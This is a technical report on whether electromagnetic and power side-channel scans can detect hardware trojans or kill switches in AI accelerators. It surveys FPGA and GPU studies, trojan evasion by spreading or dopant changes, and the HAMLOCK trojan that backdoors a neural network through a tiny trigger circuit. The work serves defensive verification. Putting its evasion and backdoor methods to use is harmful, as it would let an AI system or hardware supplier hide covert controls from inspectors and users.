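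### The chip's own behaviour

The last option is to compare a chip with itself, which is called self-referencing. *Variability aware Golden Reference Free methodology for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2022) lists two main advantages: the inspector needs no reference chip, and differences between chips no longer matter. In principle, self-referencing also works when every chip carries the same hidden function, as long as the function makes one part of the measurement differ from another.

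In one version, the inspector runs a program twice from the same starting state and compares the fields. A clean chip should produce the same field both times, apart from noise. A hidden timer would have counted further by the second run, so different parts of it would switch. Process variation cancels out because both runs use the same transistors. But this method would miss the comparator in the secret-number example, which would react to the same data in the same way each time. An accelerator's legitimate timers and temperature controls also change between runs, so they can cause differences too.

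Another version compares copies of the same processing core on one chip. A data-centre GPU contains more than a hundred of these copies, and a hidden circuit in one of them might stand out. The comparison fails if the designer put the circuit in all of them. It also doesn't remove the effects of process variation within the chip or of differences in the power wiring around each core.

Tahghigh and Salmani, at Howard University, published three methods in early 2026 that look for statistical patterns in a single circuit's electromagnetic field. All three use Gaussian mixture models, which describe a set of measurements as a sum of bell curves. To choose the number of curves, the software uses a formula that rewards a close fit but penalises each extra curve.

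Their February method detects trojans that activate during the test. It turns each trace into an image of how its frequencies change over time, then uses a neural network and further processing to reduce the image to a single number. If the trojan activates in some traces, the numbers from those traces should form a second bell curve. The software flags a chip as suspicious if two curves fit the numbers much better than one and the second accounts for at least 20 percent of the traces.

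The researchers tested four trojans in an encryption circuit on an FPGA, running 1,000 encryptions for each. The second curve accounted for 50, 40, 21 and 35 percent of the traces, so all four met the criterion. A clean circuit needed only one curve. The trojan that scored 21 percent barely passed. It was active in just 106 of the 1,000 encryptions, so about half of the traces that looked abnormal must have come from encryptions in which it was dormant.

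The 20 percent limit would also exclude the trojans the method is meant to detect. Tahghigh and Salmani expect triggered trojans to appear in only 2 to 5 percent of traces, which would count as "not suspicious". A kill switch that never activates during the test wouldn't form a second curve.

The other two methods look for always-on trojans. In *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection* (January 2026), Tahghigh and Salmani compared 500 recordings of a clean encryption circuit with 500 of the same circuit leaking its key. They split the recordings into time windows of various lengths and counted the bell curves needed to describe the frequencies in each case. The number fell as the windows got longer for the clean circuit, but was lower and steadier for the infected one, at about three for medium-length windows. They concluded that a persistent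 signal from the trojan suppresses the circuit's natural variety.

In March, Tahghigh and Salmani (2026) tested a key-leaking trojan based on the same standard design, and a ring oscillator made of 101 gates, in *Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Reference-Free Detection*. They limited the software to 10 curves. This time the key-leaking trojan needed close to 10 at every window length, so the sign of infection had changed from unusually few curves to unusually many. The ring oscillator needed steadily fewer curves as the windows got longer, as the clean circuit had in January.

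The two methods process the signals slightly differently, which may explain part of the reversal. In both studies, the key-leaking trojan still gave steadier results than the clean circuit. But the researchers could recognise the abnormal results because they had also measured a clean version of the circuit, so in practice they used a reference. An inspector with one unknown chip would have only one set of curves, with no clean set for comparison. Neither method has a fixed threshold, so neither has a false-alarm rate. Tahghigh and Salmani also warn that the probe's position and surrounding noise can affect the result.

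### What the scores mean for an unknown chip

A test on one FPGA compares two designs on the same transistors, with the probe in the same place, to show whether their emissions differ by more than the measurement noise. But an inspector has to compare different chips, so the most relevant experiments test the software on chips it has no earlier measurements from.

| Study | FPGAs | Trojans | Where the expectation came from | Result |
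|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo and colleagues | 8 | 3 dormant | Average of the same 8 chips | 74–95% detected, with 26–5% false alarms |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2019, main test | 10 | 3 dormant | One clean chip, not among the 9 tested | All detected, no false alarms |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2020 | 100 | 9 dormant | Other boards in the batch | All boards sorted correctly |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 | 17, active or dormant | Traces from the same chip | 98.7% of unseen trojans detected |
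| Tahghigh and Salmani, January | 1 | 1 always on | The chip's own signal | Visible difference, no threshold |
| Tahghigh and Salmani, February | 1 | 4 triggered | The chip's own signal | All 4 flagged |
| Tahghigh and Salmani, March | 1 | 2 always on | The chip's own signal | Visible differences, no threshold |

Wang and colleagues tested their network on trojans that were not in its training data, but they describe only one chip. Their 98.7 percent detection rate therefore applies to new trojans on a chip whose clean behaviour the network was trained on. On a second chip, the detection rate could stay high while the false-alarm rate rose sharply, because the network labels anything unlike its clean examples as a trojan, and a clean chip with slightly different transistors might also look unlike them. The experiment did not include a second clean chip to test this.

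The Howard methods aren't trained on labelled examples, so they can't overfit to one chip in the same way. But Tahghigh and Salmani set their criteria using one clean design, apparently on one chip. Another clean chip, or a clean program with two distinct phases of activity, might also produce a second bell curve.

The backscattering results are much stronger evidence because they cover different boards, but they include too few boards to establish a very low false-alarm rate. If a test raises no false alarms on n clean chips, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the true rate is about 3/n. For the nine boards in the 2019 test, an exact calculation gives a limit of 28 percent. With around 50 clean boards, as in a typical batch from the 2020 test, the limit is about 6 percent, or 6,000 false alarms in a shipment of 100,000. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent would require testing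 about 3,000 clean chips without a false alarm.

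## How placement and spread limit detection

Whoever inserts a trojan chooses where to place it and whether to keep its circuitry together or spread it out. These choices can affect detection as much as the quality of the inspector's probe can.

### Depth, metal and loud neighbours

Heyszl, Merli and colleagues (2012), in *Strengths and Limitations of High-Resolution Electromagnetic Field Measurements for Side-Channel Analysis*, measured how much position matters. They opened an FPGA with a die about 4 millimetres square and loaded it with two identical circuits, each roughly a quarter of a millimetre wide, with their centres 0.9 millimetres apart. Both circuits ran continuously, but the first repeated its calculation every 87 clock cycles and the second every 81. The team cut a recording into 87-cycle pieces and averaged them, which preserved the first circuit's signal and averaged out the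 second's. This let them measure each circuit separately as they moved a coil 150 micrometres wide across the die.

With the coil about 50 micrometres above the front of the die, a circuit's signal was at best 1.7 times as strong as the noise. Raising the coil by 300 micrometres, about the thickness of the packaging above the die, cut this ratio by a factor of 11. Averaging would need about 130 times as many traces to make up the loss.

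Depth inside the package weakens the field at the probe, just as distance outside it does. The bottom of a memory stack, for example, lies about 0.7 millimetres below the top. If a probe is 1 millimetre from a circuit at the top, the field from the same circuit at the bottom is about five times weaker. The other dies in the stack also add their own fields.

The best ratio measured from the back of the FPGA was about 5.6 times worse than from the front. This matters for accelerators, whose dies lie face down. Heyszl and colleagues suggest that the ratio was worse partly because of the silicon in between, and partly because the upper metal layers, which carry much of the signal, are further from a probe at the back. Metal above a circuit therefore doesn't always hide it, since the circuit's own wiring produces part of the field that the inspector wants to measure. But lids and shared power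 wiring do interfere with the measurement.

The signals also differed in frequency. The signal close to one of the circuits lay between 100 megahertz and 1.5 gigahertz. The signal near what was probably the supply wiring was stronger but mostly below 200 megahertz, because capacitance on the chip smooths out fast changes on their way to the supply. The team suggests filtering out everything below 200 megahertz to find local sources. This would be counterproductive on an accelerator with a copper lid, because the lid blocks the frequencies that the filter keeps.

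When the coil was directly above one circuit, the signal from the other circuit, less than a millimetre away, was very weak. The researchers also measured the whole chip's supply current, which gave a signal 1.1 times as strong as the noise. The coil therefore worked better than a simple current measurement only when it was in the right place, and an inspector looking for an unknown circuit doesn't know where that is.

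A hidden circuit is harder to find when nearby circuits draw a lot of current, even if the probe is directly above it. Averaging doesn't remove the field from the nearby circuits, so the inspector has to subtract the field expected from a clean chip, and the error in that estimate grows with the nearby circuits' current. The hypothetical hidden block, which draws 0.44 milliamps, would add 0.44 percent to the current in a quiet square millimetre that draws 0.1 amps, but only 0.022 percent in a square millimetre of arithmetic units that draws 2 amps. If clean chips vary by 1 percent in both places, the block is 20 times harder to distinguish beside the arithmetic units.

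If the inspector ran a workload that leaves the arithmetic units idle, the comparator in the secret-number example would hardly switch either, because it monitors the wires that feed those units.

Attackers aren't completely free to choose where they place a trojan. Using backscattering, Nguyen and colleagues found that a trigger is easier to detect when it is further from the wires it monitors. Moving the payload made almost no difference, because only one wire linked it to the trigger, and the signal on that wire never changed while the trojan was dormant. An inspector with design information could therefore concentrate on the wires a trigger would most likely need to monitor, but would learn little about where the payload is.

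### Size and activity on real chips

Process variation adds to the effects of position. In *Method taking into account process dispersion to detect hardware Trojan Horse*, Ngo, Najm and colleagues (2016) tested trojan detection on ten FPGAs running an encryption circuit. They point out that a trojan's exact size and location, as well as process variation, strongly affect measurements on real chips, and they propose a measure of the combined effect.

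The researchers' measure gives the probability of detecting a trojan as a function of its activity, even before it is triggered. Activity is a better guide than size, since a small trigger that checks every passing number can draw more current than a large idle payload. For trojans larger than 1 percent of the encryption circuit, they report a detection probability above 99 percent, with 0.017 percent missed.

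This is far better than largely the same team's 2015 result. Using eight FPGAs from the same family, Ngo and colleagues estimated that they would miss 17 percent of trojans that each made up 1 percent of the circuit. If both studies set the threshold halfway between the clean and infected averages, the trojan's effect was 1.9 times the normal spread in the 2015 study and 7.2 times in the other. The studies scored their recordings differently, and trojans of similar size can differ in activity and position. A detection rate for one trojan may therefore not hold for another of the same size.

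Ten chips are also too few to directly demonstrate a miss rate of 0.017 percent, or about one in 6,000. A figure that small assumes that the readings follow a bell curve even far from the average. The hypothetical block is also much smaller than these trojans. Its share at a distance of 1 millimetre is 0.04 percent, one twenty-fifth of the share in the 99 percent result.

### One signal in one cell or many

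Hidden circuitry is harder to find when it is divided into many small parts across the die than when it sits in a single block with the same total signal.

Suppose a scan divides the die into 10,000 small square cells and takes one reading from each. The inspector knows the reading a clean chip would give in each cell. Each reading has a random error with standard deviation σ, independent of the errors in other cells. The hidden circuit adds a total of 10σ to the readings.

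The inspector has to search all the cells, so the threshold must be high enough that random errors seldom cross it. A common rule for N cells is

threshold ≈ σ√(2 ln N)

For 10,000 cells, this gives a threshold of about 4.3σ. One clean cell in 117,000 exceeds it, so about 8 percent of clean chips cause a false alarm. Limiting false alarms to 0.1 percent of clean chips would require a threshold of 5.2σ.

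If the whole hidden circuit is in one cell, the reading there rises by 10σ. This is well above either threshold, and it also shows the inspector where the circuit is.

If the circuit is spread equally over 100 cells, each reading rises by 0.1σ. This raises the chance that some cell on the chip crosses 4.3σ by about 0.04 percentage points, so the search is practically useless.

An inspector who knew exactly which 100 cells to check could add up their readings. The signals add up to 10σ again, but the independent errors accumulate to √100 × σ, which is also 10σ. The trojan therefore shifts the result by one standard deviation. In general, if a total signal S is spread equally over k cells, the best possible score is

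d = S / (σ√k)

With a score of 1, a test that wrongly flags 8 percent of clean chips catches about 35 percent of infected ones. Reducing the false alarms to 0.1 percent of clean chips lowers the catch rate to about 2 percent.

A real inspector doesn't know the pattern. There are about 10²⁴² ways to choose 100 cells out of 10,000, and some look suspicious on any chip. The highest 100 readings on a clean chip average about 2.7σ by chance. Adding them up gives a score of about 27, so a true pattern with a score of 1 doesn't stand out. The inspector could instead add up all 10,000 cells, which requires no knowledge of the pattern, but this lowers the true pattern's score to 0.1.

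A trojan is easier to find if its 100 cells are next to each other, because the inspector can then try a few thousand square areas instead of every combination of cells. The programmable coils that Wang and colleagues built into a chip use this principle, since their size can be set to roughly match a trojan's. But a coil large enough to cover a trojan's scattered parts also picks up signals from all the legitimate circuits between them.

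The model uses a finer resolution than a real scan is likely to achieve. On an 800-square-millimetre die, 10,000 cells would each be 0.28 millimetres wide, so the probe would have to be about that close to the circuits, but a full-thickness die alone keeps it further away. At a distance of 1 millimetre, a scan can distinguish only about 800 cells, so even a compact trojan shares its cell with far more legitimate circuitry than in the model.

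### What averaging can recover

If σ consists entirely of measurement noise, averaging 100 times as many traces reduces σ tenfold. The known 100-cell pattern then scores 10, the same as the concentrated trojan did originally. If the inspector doesn't know the pattern, an even chance that at least one of the 100 cells crosses the threshold requires about 340 times the original number of traces.

Collecting more traces is slow but possible. With 1,000 traces per cell, 1 millisecond per trace and 1 second to move the probe between cells, the original scan takes under six hours. With 100 times as many traces, it takes 12 days, and with 340 times as many, it takes 39 days.

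Process variation sets a limit that longer scans can't overcome. If the differences between clean chips have a standard deviation of half the original σ in each cell, and measurement noise accounts for the rest, even unlimited averaging can only double the original score.

| Cells sharing the signal | Signal in each cell | Score with a known pattern | Score with 100 times the traces, no process variation | Highest possible score with process variation of σ/2 |
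|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10σ | 10 | 100 | 20 |
| 10 | 1σ | 3.2 | 32 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 0.1σ | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.001σ | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 |

Measuring more chips can lower that limit. If 200 chips contain the trojan in the same cells and another 200 are known to be clean, the inspector can compare the averages of the two groups. Averaging shrinks the differences between individual chips tenfold, which raises the best score for 100 cells from 2 to 20. But averaging doesn't remove differences that affect a whole production run, such as a slightly thinner metal layer. It also requires 200 clean chips, which don't exist if the designer put the trojan in every copy.

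Spreading can also work against the attacker by increasing the total signal, which the model keeps fixed. Parts that work together need wires between them, and longer wires have more capacitance to charge. When Heyszl and colleagues distributed their two test circuits over a larger area, the signal became significantly stronger relative to the noise. The total signal would have to grow tenfold to cancel the benefit of spreading over 100 cells. Heyszl and colleagues don't report how much it grew, so their experiment doesn't show whether the increase outweighs the benefit.

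In *EM-based detection of hardware trojans on FPGAs*, Soll, Korak and colleagues (2014) added a trojan that could disable an encryption engine. They varied its location and how widely its logic was spread, and measured the field close to the chip. They could tell the infected designs from the clean one. The trojan resembled a kill switch, but the researchers had a clean design for comparison and the FPGA was much simpler than an accelerator.

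### An off-switch with thousands of parts

When logic is spread across a chip and every part is a complete circuit, each part adds to the total signal instead of taking a share of a fixed one. The off-switch that Petrie proposes for AI accelerators is a detailed example. The proposal is public, and a manufacturer that adopted it openly would not be adding a trojan, but it can be used to test whether a scan would notice a large amount of undisclosed logic spread across a chip.

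Petrie's design places thousands of independent security blocks among an accelerator's ordinary circuits. Each block controls a small but essential operation, such as routing data left or right, and stores a usage allowance. The allowance is zero when the chip starts and falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops the logic it controls. To raise the allowance, the block generates a random number and sends it to the party that authorises the chip's use, which returns a digitally signed licence for that number. The design is meant to make the off-switch hard to remove, because an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

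Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, mostly to check signatures. A chip with 10,000 blocks would contain 400 million extra transistors, or about 0.5 percent of the number in an H100. If they drew a proportional share of the power, they would add 4.4 amps to the chip's 875.

The security blocks make up a two-hundredth of the design, which is well within the reach of a comparison with clean chips. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013), in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, write that such comparisons can typically detect trojans as small as a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the design. But if total current varies among clean chips with a standard deviation of 1 percent, an extra 0.5 percent isn't convincing evidence about any single chip. With 100 chips with the blocks and 100 without, the difference between the averages would have a standard error of 0.14 percent, and the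 blocks would stand out by about 3.5 standard errors.

Without trusted reference chips, an inspector who measures 875 amps can't tell that the chip would draw 870.6 amps without the blocks, a difference of 0.5 percent. A 4-millivolt change in the supply voltage has about the same effect on the current, and a small change in temperature can too.

A field map made from outside the package wouldn't help much. Spread evenly over 800 square millimetres, the blocks would be about 0.28 millimetres apart. At a height of 1 millimetre, a field pattern with this spacing is billions of times weaker than at the surface, so the map would show only a uniform increase. With a sensor 10 micrometres from the circuits of an opened chip, the pattern would keep about 80 percent of its strength. The inspector might then notice thousands of similar structures, but an accelerator legitimately contains many of those.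 Petrie also suggests giving the blocks several layouts and designs, which would make the repetition less obvious.

Common corrections for process variation can also erase a uniform increase. Tahghigh and Salmani rescale each trace to a standard average and spread, or to a standard total energy. Nguyen and colleagues used amplitude ratios, which cancel anything that strengthens all frequencies equally. These steps remove irrelevant differences in probe height or total current, but evenly spread logic can look like such a difference. The blocks would be detectable only to the extent that they changed the signal's shape.

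Changes in current over time offer a better chance of detection. Between licences, each block does little except count operations. If the counter and its control logic account for a twentieth of the block's current and the rest is idle, all 10,000 blocks together draw about 0.2 amps, or 0.025 percent of the total. When a licence arrives, the signature-checking circuits start work, and the extra current could rise to 4.4 amps. An inspector could cancel out process variation by comparing recordings of the same chip before and during many licence checks.

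Two of Petrie's protective measures would make detection harder by flattening the burst of activity that the inspector is looking for. One varies the timing of important checks from block to block, so that an attacker can't disrupt them all at once. The other evens out power use and electromagnetic emissions, so that they don't reveal secrets.

The random-number generators could also emit a detectable signal. Petrie suggests building them from ring oscillators, which switch at their own frequencies rather than following the chip's clock. Averaging clock-aligned traces would remove these signals, so the inspector would have to average the strength of each frequency instead. Process variation gives each oscillator a slightly different frequency, so 10,000 of them would produce a broad rise rather than a sharp peak. Accelerators may also contain ring oscillators for ordinary purposes, such as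 measuring temperature.

A scan without a reference might therefore detect the off-switch by its behaviour, but probably not by its total signal. The inspector would need to know when licences arrive to time the recordings, and would then already know that the chip has an off-switch. For a disclosed off-switch, a scan could help confirm that the blocks are active. It couldn't realistically confirm whose public key they contain, which determines who can issue licences. To detect unauthorised changes, Petrie relies on auditing the design and taking apart a sample of finished chips.

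### Functions that add little or no circuitry

Scans work best when a hidden function adds transistors, wires or switching. Some functions add almost none.

Becker and colleagues showed that a factory could alter the electrical properties of existing transistors without adding transistors or wires. All the wiring layers still match the design, so ordinary optical inspection is unlikely to reveal the change. In one example, they weakened a random-number generator based on Intel's design, and it still passed its built-in self-test and a standard set of randomness tests.

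A search for extra current would find nothing. Some of the altered circuits would switch less than they should, so a careful comparison might find a slightly weaker field. But the difference would come from only a few hundred storage cells, and the inspector would still need a clean chip to know how strong the field should be. An alteration like this is permanent and isn't triggered by a command, so it's more like a deliberate weakness than a kill switch.

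Ghandali, Moos and colleagues (2019), in *Side-Channel Hardware Trojan for Provably-Secure SCA-Protected Implementations*, built a trojan that leaks an encryption chip's secret key through its emissions only when the chip runs outside its specified limits. They had two chips manufactured, one in 90-nanometre and one in 65-nanometre technology. The trojan depends mainly on changed transistor properties, and its few extra components take up less than half a percent of the encryption circuit's area. Under normal conditions, the chips' emissions gave no usable information about the key.

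Their tests checked for leaks of the key, not for the trojan itself, so they don't prove that a comparison with clean chips would fail. But the trojan would stay dormant during any scan that keeps the chip within its specified limits, and inspectors would have to detect it from changes smaller than many of the trojans in the scanning experiments. They could also test at unusual voltages and clock speeds, but each new setting requires another set of expected readings and could damage an expensive chip.

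*Soft-HaT* (2020) describes a trojan that connects to the rest of the chip only after software activates it, and demonstrates it on an open-source chip design and an FPGA. Before activation, the trojan's logic doesn't load the wires it will later monitor or control. This removes much of the current and the effect on reflected signals that could reveal a dormant trigger. The unconnected logic still takes up space on the die and, if powered, leaks a little current. Measuring the power supply's capacitance might therefore detect it, but a small amount of logic would be hard to distinguish from process variation.

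A clean scan on delivery doesn't guarantee a clean result later, because hidden logic can be connected in between. If the inspector keeps the first scan, a later scan of the same chip can be compared with it, which cancels most process variation. The remaining differences would include the newly connected logic, ordinary ageing and changes in probe position. But the second scan has to take place after the logic is connected and before someone uses it. If the chip shuts down as soon as the logic is connected, there is no time to scan it.

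Firmware controls don't require even this small physical change. Petrie earlier proposed a firmware off-switch that uses security hardware already in chips, and considers this the fastest way to introduce a hardware-backed off-switch.

Since such code adds no circuitry, a scan can detect it only while it runs. Suppose a control processor checks for permission once a day, and the check takes 10 microseconds (10,000 clock cycles at 1 gigahertz). An inspector who records for 10 seconds at each point has about a 1 in 8,600 chance of catching the check at any one point. Even if a recording catches it, the check appears in only one of the recording's 10,000 one-millisecond traces, so averaging them makes its signal 10,000 times weaker. The inspector could examine the traces individually, but they are noisier than the average, and routine tasks such as temperature control also produce irregular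 activity.

Comparing two firmware versions on the same chip would remove process variation and might show that the control processor behaves differently, though any ordinary update could cause such a difference. An inspector might learn from the field when a new routine runs and how long it takes, but couldn't tell whether it checks a licence or adjusts a fan.

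## What scans of GPUs and AI accelerators have shown

Almost all the evidence on trojan detection comes from FPGAs and small encryption chips. A search on 6 December 2026 of research preprints posted since January 2025 found no electromagnetic test for trojans on any GPU or data-centre accelerator. The search did not cover older papers or private tests by companies and governments. The 2026 trojan studies by Tahghigh and Salmani and by Senevirathne and Rezaei used FPGAs.

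Security researchers have measured the electromagnetic fields of working GPUs to find out what software is running on them, rather than to look for trojans. Their results show how much information leaks from real AI hardware and which kinds of activity are easy to detect.

### Radio signals from graphics cards

Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, in *Graphics Peeping Unit* (2022), looked for emissions at the clock frequencies of six AMD and Nvidia graphics cards. They found almost no signal from the processing cores' clock, but the memory clock was easy to receive, often from more than 6 metres away. Its signal appeared and disappeared as the card changed speed to match its workload. They used this pattern to identify which web page a user was visiting, with up to 93.2 percent accuracy.

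Memory traffic also reveals the structure of a neural network. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2022), Maia, Xiao and colleagues inferred the structure from a GPU's magnetic field, but their sensor had to be within millimetres of the card's power cable. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (2026), presented at the security conference NDSS, Xiao, Feng and colleagues inferred it with an antenna that was usually 1 metre away. They tested five Nvidia gaming cards inside an ordinary computer and did not modify the hardware, so the coolers stayed on.

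Each type of layer in a neural network reads and writes memory differently, and the strength of the cards' emissions near 5 gigahertz rose and fell with this memory traffic. On 260 networks it had not seen, the team's software correctly identified the layer type in 97.6 percent of the time steps and 94.0 percent of the layers' settings. Each recording took 0.12 seconds on average. On one of the cards, accuracy for layer types was still 86.7 percent at 5 metres but fell to 42.3 percent at 7 metres.

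These are strong results for a distant antenna, but the signal comes from heavy traffic between a GPU and its memory. The software worked with 10,000 samples a second, so each sample covered about 150,000 cycles of a 1.5-gigahertz clock. A few extra gates that switch within some of those cycles would make no visible difference. The antenna also can't show where on the chip a signal starts, because from far away it can't normally separate sources closer together than about half a wavelength. At 5 gigahertz, that is 3 centimetres, roughly the width of an accelerator's die.

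The expected signal also varied a lot between setups. When Xiao and colleagues trained their classifier on one generation of cards and tested it on another, its accuracy at identifying layer types fell to 70.5 percent on average. Switching to a different software library on the same card reduced accuracy from 97.1 to 66.9 percent. An inspector comparing a suspect GPU with a reference would have to run exactly the same software on both, because an ordinary software difference can change the field far more than a small trojan would.

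Signals from data-centre accelerators may be harder to pick up than those from gaming cards. Gaming cards send data across the circuit board to separate memory chips, while the H100 and similar products keep their memory inside the package, with much shorter wires. Data-centre accelerators also sit in metal servers next to other GPUs running similar work. Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas to separate the signals of several GPUs, but have not tested this.

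### Coils close to the die

A coil near the chip can detect much finer detail. Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, measured the GPU of a Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer for devices such as robots. They collected 15 million traces over 10 days and recovered the weights (the numbers learned in training) of a tiny neural network with two layers of five weights each. The clearest signal came from between two capacitors rather than directly above the chip, so here too the signal's position didn't reveal which circuit caused it.

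*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic for AI models in modern Nvidia GPUs, including data-centre GPUs. The researchers used a newer model, the Jetson Orin Nano, whose die has no metal lid. They placed a small coil directly over or next to one of the processing blocks on the exposed silicon. They do not report whether they removed a cooler, but a heatsink cannot have covered the coil's position.

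With the GPU running at 920 megahertz, researchers recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. Their paper gives two figures for the average number of traces needed, 300,000 and 100,000. A refined method needed just over 10,000 traces for one weight.

The signal they recovered was small. It came from 16 results being stored at about the same time, which changes at most 512 bits if each result takes up 32. The researchers predicted how many bits would change for each possible weight, then checked which prediction correlated best with the recorded field. As a rule of thumb, a correlation stands out from chance when it exceeds

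r ≈ 4/√n

where n is the number of traces. For 100,000 traces this is about 0.013. The share of the signal's variation that the prediction explains is r², so it can be as low as 0.016 percent. A fast clock and many parallel circuits therefore don't by themselves hide a small signal from a nearby coil.

But the method only works with a prediction to test. Horvath and colleagues knew the network's structure, chose its inputs and had only 256 possible values to try for each weight. An inspector who suspected a comparator like the one in the secret-number example could try something similar, because any 8 bits of the secret number also have only 256 possible values. But the signal would be much weaker, because the gate that detects a match on those 8 bits switches about once in 128 random numbers, while hundreds of stored bits can change each time a tensor core writes its results. The inspector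 would also have to guess the trojan's design and which wires it monitors.

Choosing where to put the coil also required prior knowledge. Horvath and colleagues used an infrared image of the die to find the processing blocks, because scanning the whole die blindly would have taken "enormous effort". They then checked which spots leaked information about the weights. An inspector looking for an unknown circuit would still have to scan the whole die.

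The GPU also doesn't always run the same calculation in the same clock cycle, so the researchers smoothed each trace over three to five cycles. If an event falls at random in any of four neighbouring cycles, its peak in the average trace is only a quarter as high, and recovering it takes 16 times as many traces as it would with constant timing. Adding the four cycles together restores the full signal but doubles the noise, so the inspector still needs four times as many. Fixing the clock speed doesn't solve this, because the variation comes from how the GPU schedules its work.

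Horvath and colleagues also measured an RTX 4090, a gaming card, from much farther away. They did not modify its circuit board and apparently left the cooler on, since they warn that removing it could damage the card. From 100 centimetres away, through a sheet of glass, they recorded 2 million traces while the card ran a small language model. Assuming they already knew seven weights in a group, they searched for the eighth among 5,106 possible values. In three such searches, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth. At 25 centimetres without the glass, 1 million traces gave better results. They present this as proof that some information escapes, and say that its practical use is limited.

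### The current into an H200

The closest published work to a scan of a data-centre accelerator is a measurement of its supply current. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) investigated whether an outside inspector could tell if a GPU was training an AI model, which might help to verify future agreements on AI development. They clamped a Rogowski probe, a flexible coil that responds to changes in current, around the power cable of an Nvidia H200 NVL, so they did not need access to the chip or its cooler.

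The researchers made 930 five-second recordings of the card training or running 17 language models and performing 25 other workloads, such as sorting numbers. For models left out of its training data, their software distinguished training, running a model and other computation with 97 percent accuracy. Always guessing the most common class would have scored 55 percent.

The useful information was in the signal's low frequencies. During each phase of training, and when the card ran a model, less than 2 percent of the signal's power lay above 20 kilohertz. Accuracy was still 94.6 percent when the researchers reduced the sampling rate from about 10 million to 38,000 samples a second. Capacitors and voltage regulators smooth out faster changes before they reach the cable, so the cable carries little of the fast switching that could reveal a small circuit.

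A dormant trojan would be nearly invisible in this measurement. The hypothetical hidden block of 40,000 transistors uses 0.35 milliwatts when active, or 29 microamps at the 12 volts such cables usually carry. The probe would convert that current into about 1.5 microvolts, added to the signal from the whole card. If the block drew a constant current, the probe wouldn't detect it at all, because it doesn't respond to changes slower than 34 hertz. The software also discards the signal's overall size and analyzes only its shape.

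Gargiulo and Kulp tested one card and say they still need to establish whether the results hold for other cards and designs. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much clean H200s differ from one another, which matters for trojan detection.

| Study | Device | Sensor position | Cooler | Recordings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Five RTX gaming cards | Usually 1 m away | Left on | 2,600 test recordings per card | 97.6% accuracy for layer types |
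| Horvath and colleagues, close range | Jetson Orin Nano | Over or beside part of the exposed die | Not stated | 100,000–300,000 on average | All 288 first-layer weights recovered |
| Horvath and colleagues, at a distance | RTX 4090 | 100 cm away, through glass | Apparently left on | 2 million | Correct values ranked 1st, 5th and 12th of 5,106 |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 NVL | Around the supply cable | Not disturbed | 930 | 97% accuracy for three types of workload |

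### Known workloads and unknown circuits

In all four experiments, the researchers chose what the chip would do and could repeat it as often as they liked. They could therefore train or check their software against known answers, which an inspector can't do for an unknown trojan. Gargiulo and Kulp's software sorts every recording into one of three classes. If an infected GPU were training a model, the software could correctly label every recording "training" without revealing anything about the trojan.

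Detection software can miss even a large event if it doesn't check for the right signal. Gargiulo and Kulp tried to disguise training by mixing it with long stretches of ordinary model use. In the hardest case, the step that updates the model took up about 1 percent of each recording. Their original software recognised between 30 and 74 percent of these recordings as training. After they added a rule that looks for the short dip in power during an update, it recognised between 90 and 100 percent.

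Fluctuations in the current typically fell by about two-thirds during the dip, but the hypothetical block would change the chip's power by only one part in two million. The rule also required knowing the dip's shape in advance.

A GPU's signal is difficult to compare with a trusted recording even when nothing is wrong with the hardware. Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues (2025) explain in *ShadowScope* that other programs interfere with the signal, scheduling shifts or stretches parts of a program, and different inputs change the program's behaviour. They divided programs into short segments with markers at each end, then compared each segment with its own reference. On an RTX 4060 and a V100, an older data-centre GPU, this method detected several attacks on running programs at rates of up to 100 percent, with a false-alarm rate as low as zero under controlled conditions.

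In that experiment, Almusaddar and colleagues used performance counters inside the GPU and assumed that the counters were trustworthy. A buyer who suspects the chip's designer can't make that assumption. The method is also meant to detect altered programs, and a dormant trojan leaves the program unchanged. But markers of this kind could help an inspector align traces from an external coil, which would reduce the timing problem that Horvath and colleagues encountered.

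### A trojan designed for AI hardware

The trojans in most scanning experiments leak encryption keys. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) presents a trojan for chips that run neural networks. It makes an image classifier give a wrong answer when a small pattern, such as a coloured square, appears in the picture.

The attacker alters a few of the network's artificial neurons so that a particular pattern in an image produces unusually large values. The trojan in the chip then only has to check those values. The simplest version checks a single bit, which shows whether one value is positive. A second version checks 8 bits from each of three values. When the condition is met, the trojan raises the score of the answer the attacker wants. The network still gives the right answer on a clean chip, so tests of the software alone don't reveal the attack. On an infected chip, the attack worked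 on 93 to 100 percent of images with the pattern.

This division makes the trigger much smaller than if it had to recognise the pattern itself. A counter or simple logic circuit could delay the attack or require several patterns in sequence. The same trigger could also shut the chip down instead of changing an answer.

The one-bit trigger works only if the attacker can alter the network and ensure that the infected part of the chip processes the right neurons. In an unaltered network, values turn positive all the time, so the trigger would fire constantly. Amgain and colleagues assume that the chip's supplier also prepares the customer's network for the hardware, which is plausible for the small specialised devices they consider. They exclude commercial GPUs, whose owners often load their own models.

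The researchers used design software to estimate the trojan's size and power in a 45-nanometre process, without making a chip. That process is several generations older than those used for current accelerators. The one-bit version takes up 71 square micrometres and uses 8 microwatts. The three-neuron version takes up 100 square micrometres and uses 24 microwatts. A simple gate takes up about 2 square micrometres, so the larger version is equivalent to around 50 gates, or 200 transistors.

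They also estimated the size and power of circuits for three standard image-recognition networks. The table gives the larger trojan's share of each, and adds a calculation for the hypothetical 700-watt accelerator.

| Host | Area | Power | Trojan's share of area | Trojan's share of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 circuit | 0.095 mm² | 0.70 mW | 0.1% | 3.4% |
| LeNet circuit | 0.16 mm² | 52 mW | 0.06% | 0.05% |
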